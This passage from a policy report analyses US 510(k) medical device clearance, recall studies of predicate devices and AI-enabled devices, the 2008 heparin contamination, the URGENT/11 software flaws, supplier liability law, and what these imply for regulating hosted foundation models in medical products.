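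The second study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023), started with clearances instead of failures. It covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018 and used an algorithm to find the predicates in their public files. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of the devices (11.4%) had a Class I or Class II recall.

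Most devices (93.9%) named no predicate with an ongoing recall, while 4.3% named predicates with one ongoing recall, 1.0% with two and 0.8% with three or more. Devices in the last group were 9.31 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had no ongoing recalls, an increase equal to 81% of the average risk. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.84 to 15.77 points.

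The group is also small, with about 280 devices. An excess of 9.31 percentage points on 280 devices is about 26 extra recalls, out of 4,007. Even if the predicates caused the whole excess, avoiding them would have prevented fewer than 1% of the recalls. This calculation leaves out devices whose predicates had one or two ongoing recalls, or faults that nobody had yet found.

Everhart and colleagues also found fewer recalls among devices with older predicates. When the newest predicate was one standard deviation older (a measure of typical spread in the data), the probability of a recall was 0.78 points lower. *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*, a summary from the University of Minnesota, where Everhart did the work, suggests that the safety of newer predicates is less well understood. Products that change quickly may also be more likely both to have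 newer predicates and to go wrong.

The finding is consistent with the worry about predicate chains that go back to 1976, because a device with a recent predicate can still have very old ancestors, as the meshes did.

Devices with more predicates had more recalls, by 1.25 points for each standard deviation increase in the number of predicates. That fits the history of the ASR hip, whose three predicates had never been combined. The pattern could also arise because some submissions, especially for laboratory tests, cover many products at once, so they name many predicates and have more products that could need a recall.

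A May 2023 opinion piece, excerpted by Harvard Kennedy School (2023), noted that the study depended on its algorithm. Software can find device numbers fairly easily because they follow a fixed format, but a summary may also mention reference devices, which are not predicates. If the algorithm counted some of these as predicates, the results would be less accurate.

### What counts as a recall

The reasons for recalls vary widely. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) lists examples from one field. A Class I recall covered a bone putty that could catch fire if it touched an electrical surgical tool. A Class II recall covered 287,892 units of sutures after a packaging machine made holes in the wrapping of some of them. Another Class II recall covered two lasers whose label lacked the word "DANGER". A count of Class I and Class II recalls, like Everhart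 and colleagues' count, gives all three events the same weight.

Maisel (2011), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, analysed seven years of recalls for the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body. Maisel points out that companies sometimes recall devices when the chance of a malfunction or injury is below 1%. The FDA's recorded causes were:

| Cause | Share of 510(k) recalls, 2003–2009 |
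|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 28.8% |
| Device design | 28.4% |
| Materials or components | 16.3% |
| Poorly controlled changes | 11.9% |
| Employee error | 7.1% |
| Miscellaneous | 7.5% |

Design faults are the kind a device can most plausibly inherit from its predicate. A hole in a suture's wrapper, for example, comes from the packaging machine, so another company could copy the suture exactly without copying the hole. Faulty materials and components may come from a supplier that serves several companies. Most recalls in the table had causes other than the design, which is the main thing an equivalence review compares.

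The absence of a recall is also weak evidence that a device is safe. In *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of them, and the FDA ordered none. The FDA has mandated only four recalls since 1990, most recently in 1992. A company that fails to notice a fault, or doesn't report it, can therefore have a clean record for years. For example, FDA inspectors found in 2023 that a manufacturer had not reported burns from its warming blankets, and the company began a recall in December 2024.

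A company can also stop selling a device without recalling the ones already in patients, as many makers of transvaginal mesh did.

A recall can still be listed as "ongoing" after the company has finished its work. It stays open until the FDA confirms that the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device. The FDA aims to confirm this within three months of the company finishing, but GAO found that it missed the target 74% of the time. If such delays were also common in the years that Everhart and colleagues studied, some of the predicates with three ongoing recalls had faults that their makers had already repaired.

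### Explanations other than the predicate

The first alternative to inheritance is that a device and its predicate are both recalled because devices of their type are risky. A ventilator's predicate is another ventilator, and ventilators are more dangerous than wound dressings. In the GAO data, anaesthesia, cardiovascular and general hospital devices accounted for 33% of all recalls but 75% of Class I recalls. Orthopaedic devices had 500 recalls, of which only two were Class I.

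Recall risk also differs by device type on the stricter route to market, premarket approval. Among devices with premarket approval in the *JAMA* study that RAPS reported, 23.3% of life-sustaining devices had Class I recalls, against 4.5% of the others. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed 28,556 devices and compared their recall hazard, the rate at which devices have their first recall over time. The hazard was 2.7 times as high for devices with premarket approval as for 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times as high for the most serious recalls. Devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with.

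Dhawan and colleagues found that 197 of the 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 had recalls (6.2%), compared with 11.4% of all other 510(k) devices. Within plastic surgery, the share ranged from 4.1% for lasers and similar equipment to 14.6% for implants and fixation devices, though the second figure is based on only six recalls among 41 devices. Surgical mesh and similar tissue products had 2.46 times the recall hazard of lasers.

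These differences alone could produce a large association between predicate and descendant recalls. Suppose there are 1,000 infusion pumps and 9,000 dressings, and each is the predicate of one later device of the same type. Pumps have a 10% chance of a Class I recall and dressings 0.5%, and a predicate's recall has no effect on its descendant. About 145 predicates would be recalled, 100 of them pumps. About 7% of their descendants would be recalled, compared with about 1.4% of the descendants of the other 9,855 predicates, which are mostly dressings. Devices with recalled predicates would therefore be about five times as likely to be recalled.

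Kadakia and colleagues used matched controls to reduce this problem. If the match was close, their ratio of 6.4 is stronger evidence than an unmatched ratio of the same size. But two devices of the same official type can still differ in risk because one has more software, stays in the body longer, or is used in sicker patients.

A second possible explanation is that both devices come from the same manufacturer. Companies often use their own earlier product as the predicate, and the Special 510(k) is a shorter submission for that purpose. Maisel found that Special submissions made up 34.2% of recalled clearances and 22.3% of the rest. The old and new models may come from the same factory, where poor quality checks can lead to recalls of both for unrelated faults. A single recall can also cover both. Maisel notes that a company may extend a recall to other products with the same possible defect,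 which is one reason 26.1% of recalled clearances had more than one recall.

A factory fault that affects both models is still a hazard in both, but comparing the models is a poor way to find it. Inspectors would be more likely to find it at the factory.

Closer scrutiny may also play a part. According to GAO, the FDA looks for trends in recent recalls by product area when it plans which factories to inspect, so a recall of one company's pump could bring inspectors to another pump maker's factory. The direct effect is probably small, since the FDA identified the problem in only 4% of recalls. Companies find most faults themselves, and a company that has just recalled one model has good reason to check its others.

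A better test would compare the predicate's fault with the new device's. Inheritance is a good explanation if both devices have the same valve and it sticks in both, but not if the predicate's valve stuck and the new device has a misprinted label. Everhart and colleagues separated the predicate recalls by stated cause, but one of the largest increases in risk was for the category "miscellaneous", according to the University of Minnesota. A recall with no specific stated cause may involve a serious fault, but we cannot tell from it which fault the new device inherited.

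### What the FDA and industry replied

Herper (2023), in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, reported that the FDA responded to Kadakia and colleagues by arguing that there were "less than 150" such recalls over five years, among more than 120,000 devices that had come through the pathway. The study's count was 156, about 0.13% of 120,000.

That is a fair point about the average device, but a Class I recall can cover thousands of units, and a small average risk can include a much higher risk for an identifiable group. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, a critic of the practice, told Herper that the problem was "relatively easy to identify". Reviewers can check a predicate's recall history before they clear a new device, while many other risk factors are hard to identify in advance.

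Eric Henry, who advises on device regulation at the law firm King & Spalding, told Schmitt (2023, *Expert*) that the studies should be a warning to manufacturers but not an indictment of the whole 510(k) programme. Companies correct products all the time, and every correction can count as a recall, so Henry would worry only about Class I recalls. A recall may also follow a change the manufacturer made after clearance, and nobody can foresee a predicate's future recalls.

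Henry is right about most of the predicates that Kadakia and colleagues found, because their recalls came after the new device's clearance. Henry's claim that a predicate counts as safe and effective because it is legally on sale is weaker, since many predicates are on sale only because they matched an earlier device. But that claim isn't needed to support Henry's advice that manufacturers monitor their predicates, and the devices those were based on, for as long as they remain on the market. A company that did this would learn of a predicate's fault even if it came to light years after clearance.

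Kadakia and colleagues called for safeguards against problematic predicates. Everhart and colleagues were more cautious, and MedTech Dive quotes them as saying that regulators "would need to weigh multiple factors" before changing the rules. Harlan Krumholz, who co-wrote the Kadakia study, said in the press release, which ScienceBlog republished as *Loophole enables FDA approval of unsafe medical devices*, that the problem lay with the law, not the FDA.

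### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the 950 devices on the FDA's AI list to its recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled. These devices had 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these, and delays or losses of function for 44.

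Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues say is about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Part of that difference may be due to age, since many AI devices are recent and any recall they have had must have come early. Survival estimates, which account for how long each device has been on the market, put recalls at 3.4% of the AI devices in the first year and 8.2% within five years. Maisel's estimates for 510(k) devices cleared in 2003 to 2009 were 1.6% and 7.4%. AI devices seem to have had more early recalls, but the five-year totals were similar, and the two groups come from different periods.

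Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for medical specialty, type of manufacturer and period of clearance. Devices made by publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. These companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press them to launch quickly. Large companies may also have more units in use and better systems for finding faults, so their recalls could partly be a sign of diligence.

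*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer analysis, gives a less clear picture of clinical validation. It followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one.

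But 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware had recalls, against 2.1% of those that were software alone. When the researchers considered all these factors together, hardware mattered most, and devices that included it had 4.45 times the recall hazard of software alone. For a typical radiology system with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, though both estimates were very uncertain. Clinical studies may well prevent some recalls, but with 43 recalled devices it is hard to separate their effect from that of the device type.

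*PROACTIVE-AI* describes a program that predicts recalls. The number of patients in clinical trials was its most influential input, which its developers see as agreeing with Lee and colleagues. However, they built the program on the same dataset as Lee and colleagues, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the FDA's public summaries for AI devices and examined how soon each device had its first adverse-event report, which is a report of an injury, death or malfunction. Devices whose main predicate had a recall history had 6.49 times the hazard of a report. The figure is close to Kadakia's 6.4, but Kadakia measured Class I recalls, which are much more serious than reports.

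A predicate with its own adverse-event report was an even stronger predictor, with a hazard ratio of 9.19. One would expect this if some device types and manufacturers generate more reports than others. Hardware changes were also associated with more reports, and clinical testing with fewer. Li and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because reports are incomplete and the public summaries leave out most of each submission.

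### Whether the records lead back to a common origin

Investigators can sometimes start with one recalled device and find others that share its fault, but the records are not organised for that purpose. The recall is in one database and the predicates are in a separate clearance summary. Kadakia and colleagues used a commercial service to find the descendants of recalled devices, and Everhart's team had to build its own database. Manufacturers don't have to tell the FDA when they compare a new device with a predicate that has an ongoing recall.

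The FDA does group recall numbers that arise from one issue, such as when a company recalls several products for the same reason. When a device has essentially the same defect as one in an earlier recall, staff may reuse the earlier assessment of the danger. The agency's annual analysis of recall trends covers whole product areas. These methods work best for similar devices, so a fault that reached a heart monitor and a feeding pump through the same supplier could appear as two unrelated problems in two product areas.

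The recorded causes do not solve this, because labels such as "device design" or "materials or components" describe where in one company's work the problem arose and do not identify other companies' products with the same problem. The gap is wider for AI. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* explains that AI devices have no code of their own in the recall data, so its researchers had to identify them from the FDA's separate list. Finding every recalled device built on a particular foundation model would require more information from elsewhere.

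Adverse-event reports could in principle give an earlier clue, but they often describe the symptom instead of the broken part. Li and colleagues found that the manufacturer of an ultrasound system had coded many reports as poor image quality, although the accompanying text described a faulty component in the probe. A search by code for defective components would have missed them.

FDA staff could make such connections by reading the reports, but the agency receives two to four million a year. Officials told GAO that they often skip reviews of companies' progress reports on recalls because they lack staff. The recall office began hiring three more people after a reorganisation in October 2024, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the hiring. GAO recommended that the health department work out how many staff the FDA needs for recalls, and the department agreed.

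Researchers in a study reported by RAPS want hospitals to record each device's unique identifier so they can find affected patients after a recall. The identifier would show which finished device a patient received, but investigators would also need a list of each device's parts to find other products with the same faulty part.

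## When many devices share one supplier's part

Manufacturers know, at least in principle, what goes into their own devices, but they seldom know who else has bought the same part. A foundation model, like a shared adhesive, can link products that have no predicate in common. The way US device law treats parts suppliers is therefore a good guide to how it would treat a model's developer.

### Who answers for a part

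US quality rules govern how companies design, make and check medical devices. The FDA revised them with effect from 2 February 2026, mainly by adopting ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems, but kept their scope. eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) covers companies that make finished devices. It does "not apply to manufacturers of components or parts of finished devices", though the FDA encourages those manufacturers to consider the rules.

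The broad definition of a component covers raw materials, pieces, software, firmware and even labels, if they are intended to be part of the finished device. It may be arguable whether a model that runs on its developer's servers is "part" of a device in this sense, but the answer hardly matters here, because the developer is exempt if the model is a component, and if it is not, the developer still doesn't make a finished device unless it sells the model for a medical purpose itself.

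The FDA makes exceptions for blood tubing and some X-ray components, which it treats as finished devices because they are accessories to other devices, according to its *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*. These exceptions cover parts with an obvious medical purpose, but would not extend to a general-purpose plastic and probably not to a general-purpose model.

The FDA controls the exempt suppliers through their customers. Under ISO 13485, a device maker has to choose suppliers that can meet its requirements, specify what it is buying, and check what arrives, with more care where the risk is greater. Where applicable, it must also get the supplier's written agreement to give notice before changing the product in a way that affects the specification. If a company neglects these duties, called purchasing controls, its device is legally adulterated, and the FDA can act against the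 device and whoever was responsible. Since February, the agency's inspectors can also read a company's audits of its suppliers, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA QMSR ISO 13485 Inspection Playbook*.

Makers of implants and life-supporting devices must keep records that trace the components too. With those records, a company that hears of a bad batch can work out which of its devices contain it. But somebody has to discover that the batch is bad first, and if a hundred companies buy the same material, each checks it separately.

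### Contaminated heparin, 2008

Manufacturers coat some catheters, stents and blood oxygenators with heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and also use it in blood collection tubes. The weak heparin solution that keeps intravenous lines open is itself a device under US law. The raw material for heparin comes mainly from pig intestines. In 2008 thousands of small farms in Chinese villages processed the intestines in workshops, consolidators mixed the batches, and refiners turned the mixture into the active ingredient. More than half of finished heparin products in the United States began with Chinese material.

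In early January 2008 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) heard of severe allergic reactions among dialysis patients. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010) describes what followed. On 7 January the FDA began investigating the dialysis facility where staff had first seen the reactions and, initially suspecting a device, contacted a device manufacturer. Two days later the CDC pointed to a possible link with heparin from Baxter, one of two companies that each supplied about half the US market. Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January. By 23 January the FDA had learned that the active ingredient came from Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), which had plants in Wisconsin and China.

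Baxter soon wanted to recall nearly all its heparin. Surgeons and dialysis centres can't do without the drug, so the FDA worked with the company to postpone the recall until the agency was sure that the other big supplier, APP, could serve almost the whole country. Until the wider recall on 29 February, the FDA advised doctors who had only Baxter's heparin to use the lowest dose they could, give it slowly and watch the patient.

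By 17 March scientists had identified the contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically modified form of a cheap arthritis remedy. It resembled heparin so closely that routine tests did not detect it. FDA officials believe someone added it to save money.

The FDA wrote to almost 100 makers and distributors of heparin devices on 8 April, three months after the CDC first pointed to heparin. Its *Important Notice to Manufacturers and Initial Distributors of Medical Devices* (2008) reminded them that they were responsible for purchasing controls and urged them to have all imported lots of the ingredient tested. It also explained that the new tests worked only on the ingredient. Nobody had a test that could find the contaminant in a finished device. The official quality standard for heparin would not detect it either, so a company that had checked every delivery against that standard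 would have accepted the contaminated heparin.

The FDA also had no full list of the devices affected. Its second letter, the *Follow-up Notice to Heparin Device Manufacturers and Initial Distributors*, asked each company to report by fax within five working days which of its devices contained heparin, who had supplied the heparin and which lots had passed the new tests. On 25 April the agency was still warning hospitals that its public list of heparin devices was incomplete. It eventually worked with 15 firms besides Baxter to recall at least 11 drug products and 72 device products.

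Injury reports were little help in tracing the contaminated products. GAO looked at 94 reports of deaths among patients who had received heparin as a drug, and only 13 gave a lot number. For heparin devices, an FDA search for matching symptoms found 23 reports from 2005 to 2007 and 91 from the first eight months of 2008. Publicity and the FDA's request for faster reporting could explain some of that rise. Three deaths involved devices known to contain contaminated heparin, though the FDA thought the contaminant was an unlikely cause. Many of the patients were already very ill.

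The FDA's structure also caused difficulty, even though the problem involved a single ingredient regulated by a single agency. The agency's drug centre led the response once the CDC had traced the reactions to the drug, and officials in the device centre later complained that the task force often left heparin devices out of its discussions and public statements.

By April the number of adverse events had returned to its earlier level, but nobody established where the contamination began. Old samples showed that contaminated heparin had entered the world supply by May 2006, some 20 months before anyone noticed. The FDA inspected no Chinese heparin firms during that time. When its inspectors later went, two consolidators refused them full access, and the agency closed both inspections with no further action. The Chinese drug regulator had sealed some firms' stocks, which kept at least one of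 them from working out which suppliers had sold it contaminated material. That firm finished its tests about a year later and dropped two suppliers. China's government denied that the contamination had happened in China and refused to let the FDA run a criminal investigation.

The FDA tested 141 heparin samples, mostly imports, up to June 2010 and found the contaminant in three, one of them after the crisis was officially over. Device makers needed a test of the ingredient, because improving their devices could not have fixed the problem. The FDA needed outside scientists, some with ties to heparin firms, to help develop that test.

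### A networking library in six operating systems

The FDA's next case concerned software, and here the agency knew of no injuries. IPnet is software that lets a computer communicate over a network. Interpeak wrote it and licensed it to several makers of operating systems for embedded computers, such as those in hospital equipment. Wind River, which makes one of those operating systems, later bought IPnet. Some of the other licensees could keep using it without support.

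In 2019 researchers at the security company Armis reported 11 vulnerabilities in IPnet, together called URGENT/11. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory in late July. The FDA then learned that other operating systems might also be affected, and its safety communication of 1 October named six (FDA 2019). An attacker might be able to take control of a device or stop it working. Device makers had by then identified an imaging system, an infusion pump and an anaesthesia machine as affected, and the FDA expected them to find more. It advised patients to ask their doctors whether their devices were at risk, but added that the doctors might not know yet.

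Wind River could repair IPnet in its own operating system. Each device maker then had to get the patch, check that its device still worked properly with it, and get it installed. For the other operating systems it was not always clear who should act, as the suppliers' answers in CISA's *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack (Update E)* show:

| Operating system | Supplier's position |
|---|---|
| VxWorks (Wind River) | Provides patches on request |
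| OSE (Enea) | Has no US customers with a support contract for IPnet |
| INTEGRITY (Green Hills) | Has told affected users and offers consulting help |
| ThreadX (Microsoft) | Never sold it with IPnet, but hardware makers may have combined them |
| ITRON (TRON Forum) | Publishes only a specification, so each user must check |
| ZebOS (IP Infusion) | No reply to CISA |

Two of the six suppliers could only say that an unknown company further down the supply chain might have added IPnet. CISA revised its advisory five times. The last revision added the manufacturer IDEC in September 2024, more than five years after the first advisory, and IP Infusion still had not replied. The other companies on the list make products such as printers, firewalls and power meters, which the FDA does not regulate.

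The absence of known injuries is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for a hip implant because an attack could look like normal network traffic. The case is more informative about how long it takes to find every copy of a part once customers have built it into their own products.

Suppliers can also lose track of their customers, which leaves them unable to warn everyone privately. In April 2021 CISA disclosed BadAlloc, a set of flaws that Microsoft researchers had found in many operating systems for embedded computers. BlackBerry, whose QNX system runs in cars, factories and medical equipment, did not announce that older versions of QNX were affected until August, when the FDA issued its own alert, according to RAPS's *FDA warns BlackBerry vulnerability*. MedTech Dive cites a Politico report that BlackBerry first denied the problem and then resisted a public announcement,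 although it could not identify all the customers who used the software.

### The software bill of materials

Since 29 March 2023, a company that applies to sell a "cyber device", broadly one with software that can connect to the internet, has had to send the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software in the device. The duty is in the statute, and failing to comply is a prohibited act, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission Deficiencies* (2026). The FDA reissued its guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), in February 2026 to match the new quality rules, but NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) notes that the duty did not change.

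With such lists on file for every device, the FDA could have searched for IPnet in 2019 without waiting for each manufacturer to come forward. But the search would have found only devices whose lists named IPnet. If a pump maker had listed VxWorks, the operating system it bought, but not the networking software inside it, the search would have missed the pump. The maker might not have known that IPnet was there if the operating system's supplier never mentioned it.

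The duty also began too late to cover much of the equipment in use. Hospitals keep infusion pumps and scanners for many years, and a device whose maker last applied to the FDA before March 2023 need not have a list. The law also doesn't require a list for a printer on the same hospital network. Because the requirement covers only software, it would not have helped the FDA find devices with heparin coatings in 2008.

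Congress wrote the provision with cybersecurity in mind, but the lists could serve other purposes. A model's tendency to drop the word "no" from medical notes is not a security vulnerability, but an investigator would need the same kind of list to find other devices that use the model. It is less clear whether the makers of those devices have to list a model that runs on another company's servers, since the device depends on that software but does not contain it.

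### Why Congress shielded suppliers of implant materials

Although suppliers know their parts best, in the 1990s Congress reduced the legal burden on implant suppliers instead of adding duties, because suppliers were leaving the market.

The best-known example is Teflon, which one company used to make jaw implants. Injured patients sued DuPont, the material's supplier. The House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits in 41 states over ten years because of Teflon worth less than $100. It won them but spent several million dollars doing so. Courts generally held that the seller of a generic material has no duty to judge whether it suits a particular implant. One federal appeals court reasoned that such a duty would force the supplier "to retain an expert in every finished product manufacturer's line of business".

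Even a supplier that won in court could spend more on its defence than it earned from medical sales, which for most suppliers were tiny. The polyester yarn that went into permanent implants was about 0.002% of the amount that other industries used. For polyacetal resin the share was 0.00025%. A supplier could therefore leave the medical market and lose almost no revenue. The committee reported that companies had withdrawn or threatened to withdraw silicone, polyethylene, surgical stainless steel and other materials. Its evidence came largely from DuPont's lawyer and a consultancy's market studies, so it may overstate how far lawsuits were to blame, and Congress found that suppliers had left "for a number of reasons". Even so, the small size of the medical market makes lawsuits a plausible explanation.

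Under the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which became law in August 1998, a person harmed by an implant generally cannot win damages from the company that supplied its raw material or a component part. The exceptions are suppliers that also made or sold the implant, or that delivered material that did not meet the contract or the agreed specifications. A supplier can ask the court to dismiss a case before discovery, the expensive exchange of documents. Campillo and Costello (2000) reported in *Suppliers and the Biomaterials Act* that implant manufacturers may be able to invoke the Act on a supplier's behalf.

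Congress states in the U.S. Code that the Act does "not protect negligent suppliers", but a patient can reach one only indirectly. The patient must first sue the implant's manufacturer, and then has 90 days after the final judgment to ask the court to bring the supplier back into the case. The court can do so only if it finds that the supplier's negligence caused the harm and that the patient probably can't recover the full damages from the other defendants. The manufacturer can make a similar request if the supplier's negligence should reduce the manufacturer's share of the damages.

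Opponents of the bill worried that if a manufacturer went bankrupt, a patient might have nobody to sue, even though a large, solvent company had supplied the material. The House Judiciary Committee replied that a manufacturer's bankruptcy gives its suppliers no new duties, and that the bill didn't change how courts already decided such cases. That is a fair description of the law, but it doesn't answer the objection, which was about who bears the loss. Congress did exclude claims over the silicone in breast implants from the bill, so those patients could still sue as before.

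Because the quality rules exempt component makers and the 1998 Act limits lawsuits, the supplier of an implant material answers mainly to its customers. This is sensible if the customers can test what they buy. In the heparin case they could not, though a supplier of contaminated heparin might still have fallen under the Act's third exception, which covers material that doesn't match the contract's description.

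### What is different about a hosted model

A hosted foundation model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and downstream products send it requests over the internet. Like these parts, it has one supplier and many buyers. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's account of the FDA's August discussion paper, notes that the model may determine what a device refuses to answer and how it formats its output, while the device's maker may have limited access to information about the model. The maker can test the outputs, but those tests may miss problems they weren't designed to detect, as heparin buyers' tests of their deliveries did.

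If medical customers bring in a small part of a model developer's income but subject it to heavy duties, the developer could forbid medical use in its terms of service, much as the material suppliers left the implant market. Whether it would do so depends on how large that part is and how the duties are written, and health care is a far bigger market for a software company than jaw implants were for DuPont.

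The developer of a hosted model can identify its customers more easily than BlackBerry could. Every request passes through its servers or those of a cloud partner, so there is a record of which accounts used a given version of the model and when. The FDA would not need to write to a hundred companies to start a list. But an account may belong to a software firm that resells access, and the developer may not know whether a customer is using the model to summarise notes for surgeons or to sort parking fines.

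Models that anyone can download are more like IPnet. Companies copy them, alter them and build them into products, and the original developer cannot list or correct the copies. A regulator that planned only for hosted models would leave out these copies, which are harder to trace.

Unlike the supplier of a device part, the developer of a hosted model can change it for every product at once. In 2019 Wind River could write a patch but could not install it in a hospital's pumps, and the pump makers had to validate it first. A change to a hosted model can fix or break all the products that use the current version within hours. Contaminated heparin moved through the supply lot by lot, so some hospitals had clean stock to fall back on. Products built on a hosted model can fall back on an earlier version only if the developer keeps it running.

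A correction that helps one product can harm another. Suppose the developer retrains the model that drops "no" from long notes, and the new version keeps every negation but writes longer summaries. The radiology tool improves, but an insurance tool with a fixed space for the summary now cuts off the last sentence, which may be the most important one. Everyone wanted heparin to be pure, but products that share a general model seldom all need the same thing from it.

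Device makers therefore need a substitute for the validation they carried out for URGENT/11. A maker can ask its supplier for a version that will not change and for notice before that version is retired, as the purchasing rules encourage, although a small company may lack the bargaining power to get either. The maker can also run its own test cases every day and check whether the answers change. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has asked for comments on how makers should detect and evaluate such changes. The options it is considering range from recording the change in the company's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Requiring prior authorisation would be hard if the maker learns of the change only afterwards.

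Taking a faulty model out of service raises the problem the FDA faced with Baxter's heparin, which it left on sale for three weeks in February 2008, despite suspecting a fault, to avoid a shortage. If many hospitals come to rely on tools built on one model, switching it off could also harm patients, and a maker that moves its tool to a different model has to test it again from the beginning.

Purchasing controls and the third exception in the 1998 Act both rely on a specification, a written standard that a delivery can be checked against. The Act covers only implants, so it would not protect the developer of a note-summarising model. A similar rule for models would have little effect while developers make their customers so few exact promises. The Act can also make a supplier liable for failing to meet specifications it set out in a master file, a confidential file submitted to the FDA. The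 agency has now suggested this kind of file for foundation models.

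## What reforms of equivalence clearance have tried to fix

Most proposals for reforming equivalence clearance have dealt with the comparison between a new device and its predicate, not with suppliers. Critics complain that matching an older device proves too little, that some predicates are out of date, that companies can choose predicates with known faults, and that the FDA learns too little about devices after they go on sale. Reformers have proposed a remedy for each complaint. The FDA and one AI company have also proposed relying more on the developer's record and less on a review of each product.

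### The advice to replace the pathway

The most radical proposal came from a review that the FDA itself commissioned. The agency asked the Institute of Medicine whether the 510(k) process protected patients and promoted innovation as well as it could. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the institute's expert committee advised the FDA to stop investing in the process and prepare a replacement.

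The committee traced the problem to the 1970s. Advisory panels had sorted types of device into classes by risk, but nobody had systematically assessed whether the individual devices on sale were safe and effective. Later devices were cleared as equivalent to these, so the same gap remained. The committee concluded that better reviews could not close it as long as the legal standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device.

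It also found that about 15% of the class II and class III submissions the FDA decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technology, and that the agency judged 99.5% of those devices equivalent. This high rate does not prove that reviewers were lax, because a company can add data or withdraw a weak submission before the decision.

The committee complained that nobody had enough information to tell how safe and effective cleared devices were, though it saw no public-health crisis and thought the long use of older devices gave some confidence in them. The FDA's data systems could not trace the history of 510(k) decisions, so staff had no systematic way to find unsafe devices that companies could still use as predicates. User fees, which companies pay towards the cost of reviews, could fund only work done before sale.

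Much of the advice therefore concerned follow-up. The committee wanted the FDA to link its records from before and after a device's sale. It also suggested testing a modified De Novo process for class II devices, in which reviewers would judge each device on its merits and could make clearance conditional on further data.

The FDA rejected the main recommendation, which was to replace the 510(k) process. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said the agency should keep the process but was open to other improvements, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Institute of Medicine Report Calls for Replacement of 510(k) Process* (2011). AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, also rejected the recommendation, as California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process* reported. The committee had made refusal easier by conceding that nobody yet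 had the evidence to design a new system, which Congress would then have had to enact.

The committee had more success with a smaller recommendation. In 2011 the FDA still allowed companies to use equivalence for 25 old types of class III device, and the committee urged it to finish dealing with them. The 2016 order on metal-on-metal hips was part of that work.

### Newer predicates and fixed criteria

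In November 2018 the FDA considered publishing the names of devices cleared on predicates more than ten years old, to encourage companies to choose newer predicates. Nearly 20% of 510(k) clearances relied on predicates that old, according to RAPS's *FDA Seeks to Overhaul 510(k) Program*. The agency also considered retiring old predicates altogether, which might have required Congress to act, according to Muoio's *FDA looks to restrict older predicate devices, introduce new regulatory pathway*.

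Public comments persuaded the FDA that looking only at a predicate's age might not lead to safer devices, as it acknowledged in its draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023). An older implant may have years of patient data, while newer software may be better protected against cyberattacks. The recall data also support this view, since devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls.

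Nor would the plan have shortened predicate chains, since a recent predicate can have very old ancestors.

The FDA kept the other part of the 2018 plan, the Safety and Performance Based Pathway. Under it, a company can show that its device meets performance criteria set by the FDA instead of testing it side by side with a predicate. A suture maker, for example, can measure its thread against a published strength requirement. The device must still have the same intended use as a predicate and raise no different questions of safety.

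Fixed criteria address drift because the minimum does not fall with each new version. But regulators can set them only when they know what to measure, so the FDA limits this route to well-understood device types. The FDA's *Safety and Performance Based Pathway* lists ten, including sutures, urinary catheters, denture resin, bone screws and soft contact lenses. The agency had hoped to make the pathway the main route for 510(k) devices, which fall into several thousand categories.

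### Predicates with known faults

A predicate loses its legal status only after the FDA or a court acts against it. Companies start almost all recalls themselves, so a recall hardly ever disqualifies a device as a predicate. This is why the ProteGen sling could remain a legal predicate after its maker withdrew it.

In 2012, Representative Ed Markey introduced the SOUND Devices Act, which would have let the FDA refuse to clear a device that repeated a design flaw behind its predicate's recall. Congress did not pass it. The 2023 *JAMA* studies of recalled predicates renewed calls for Congress to act.

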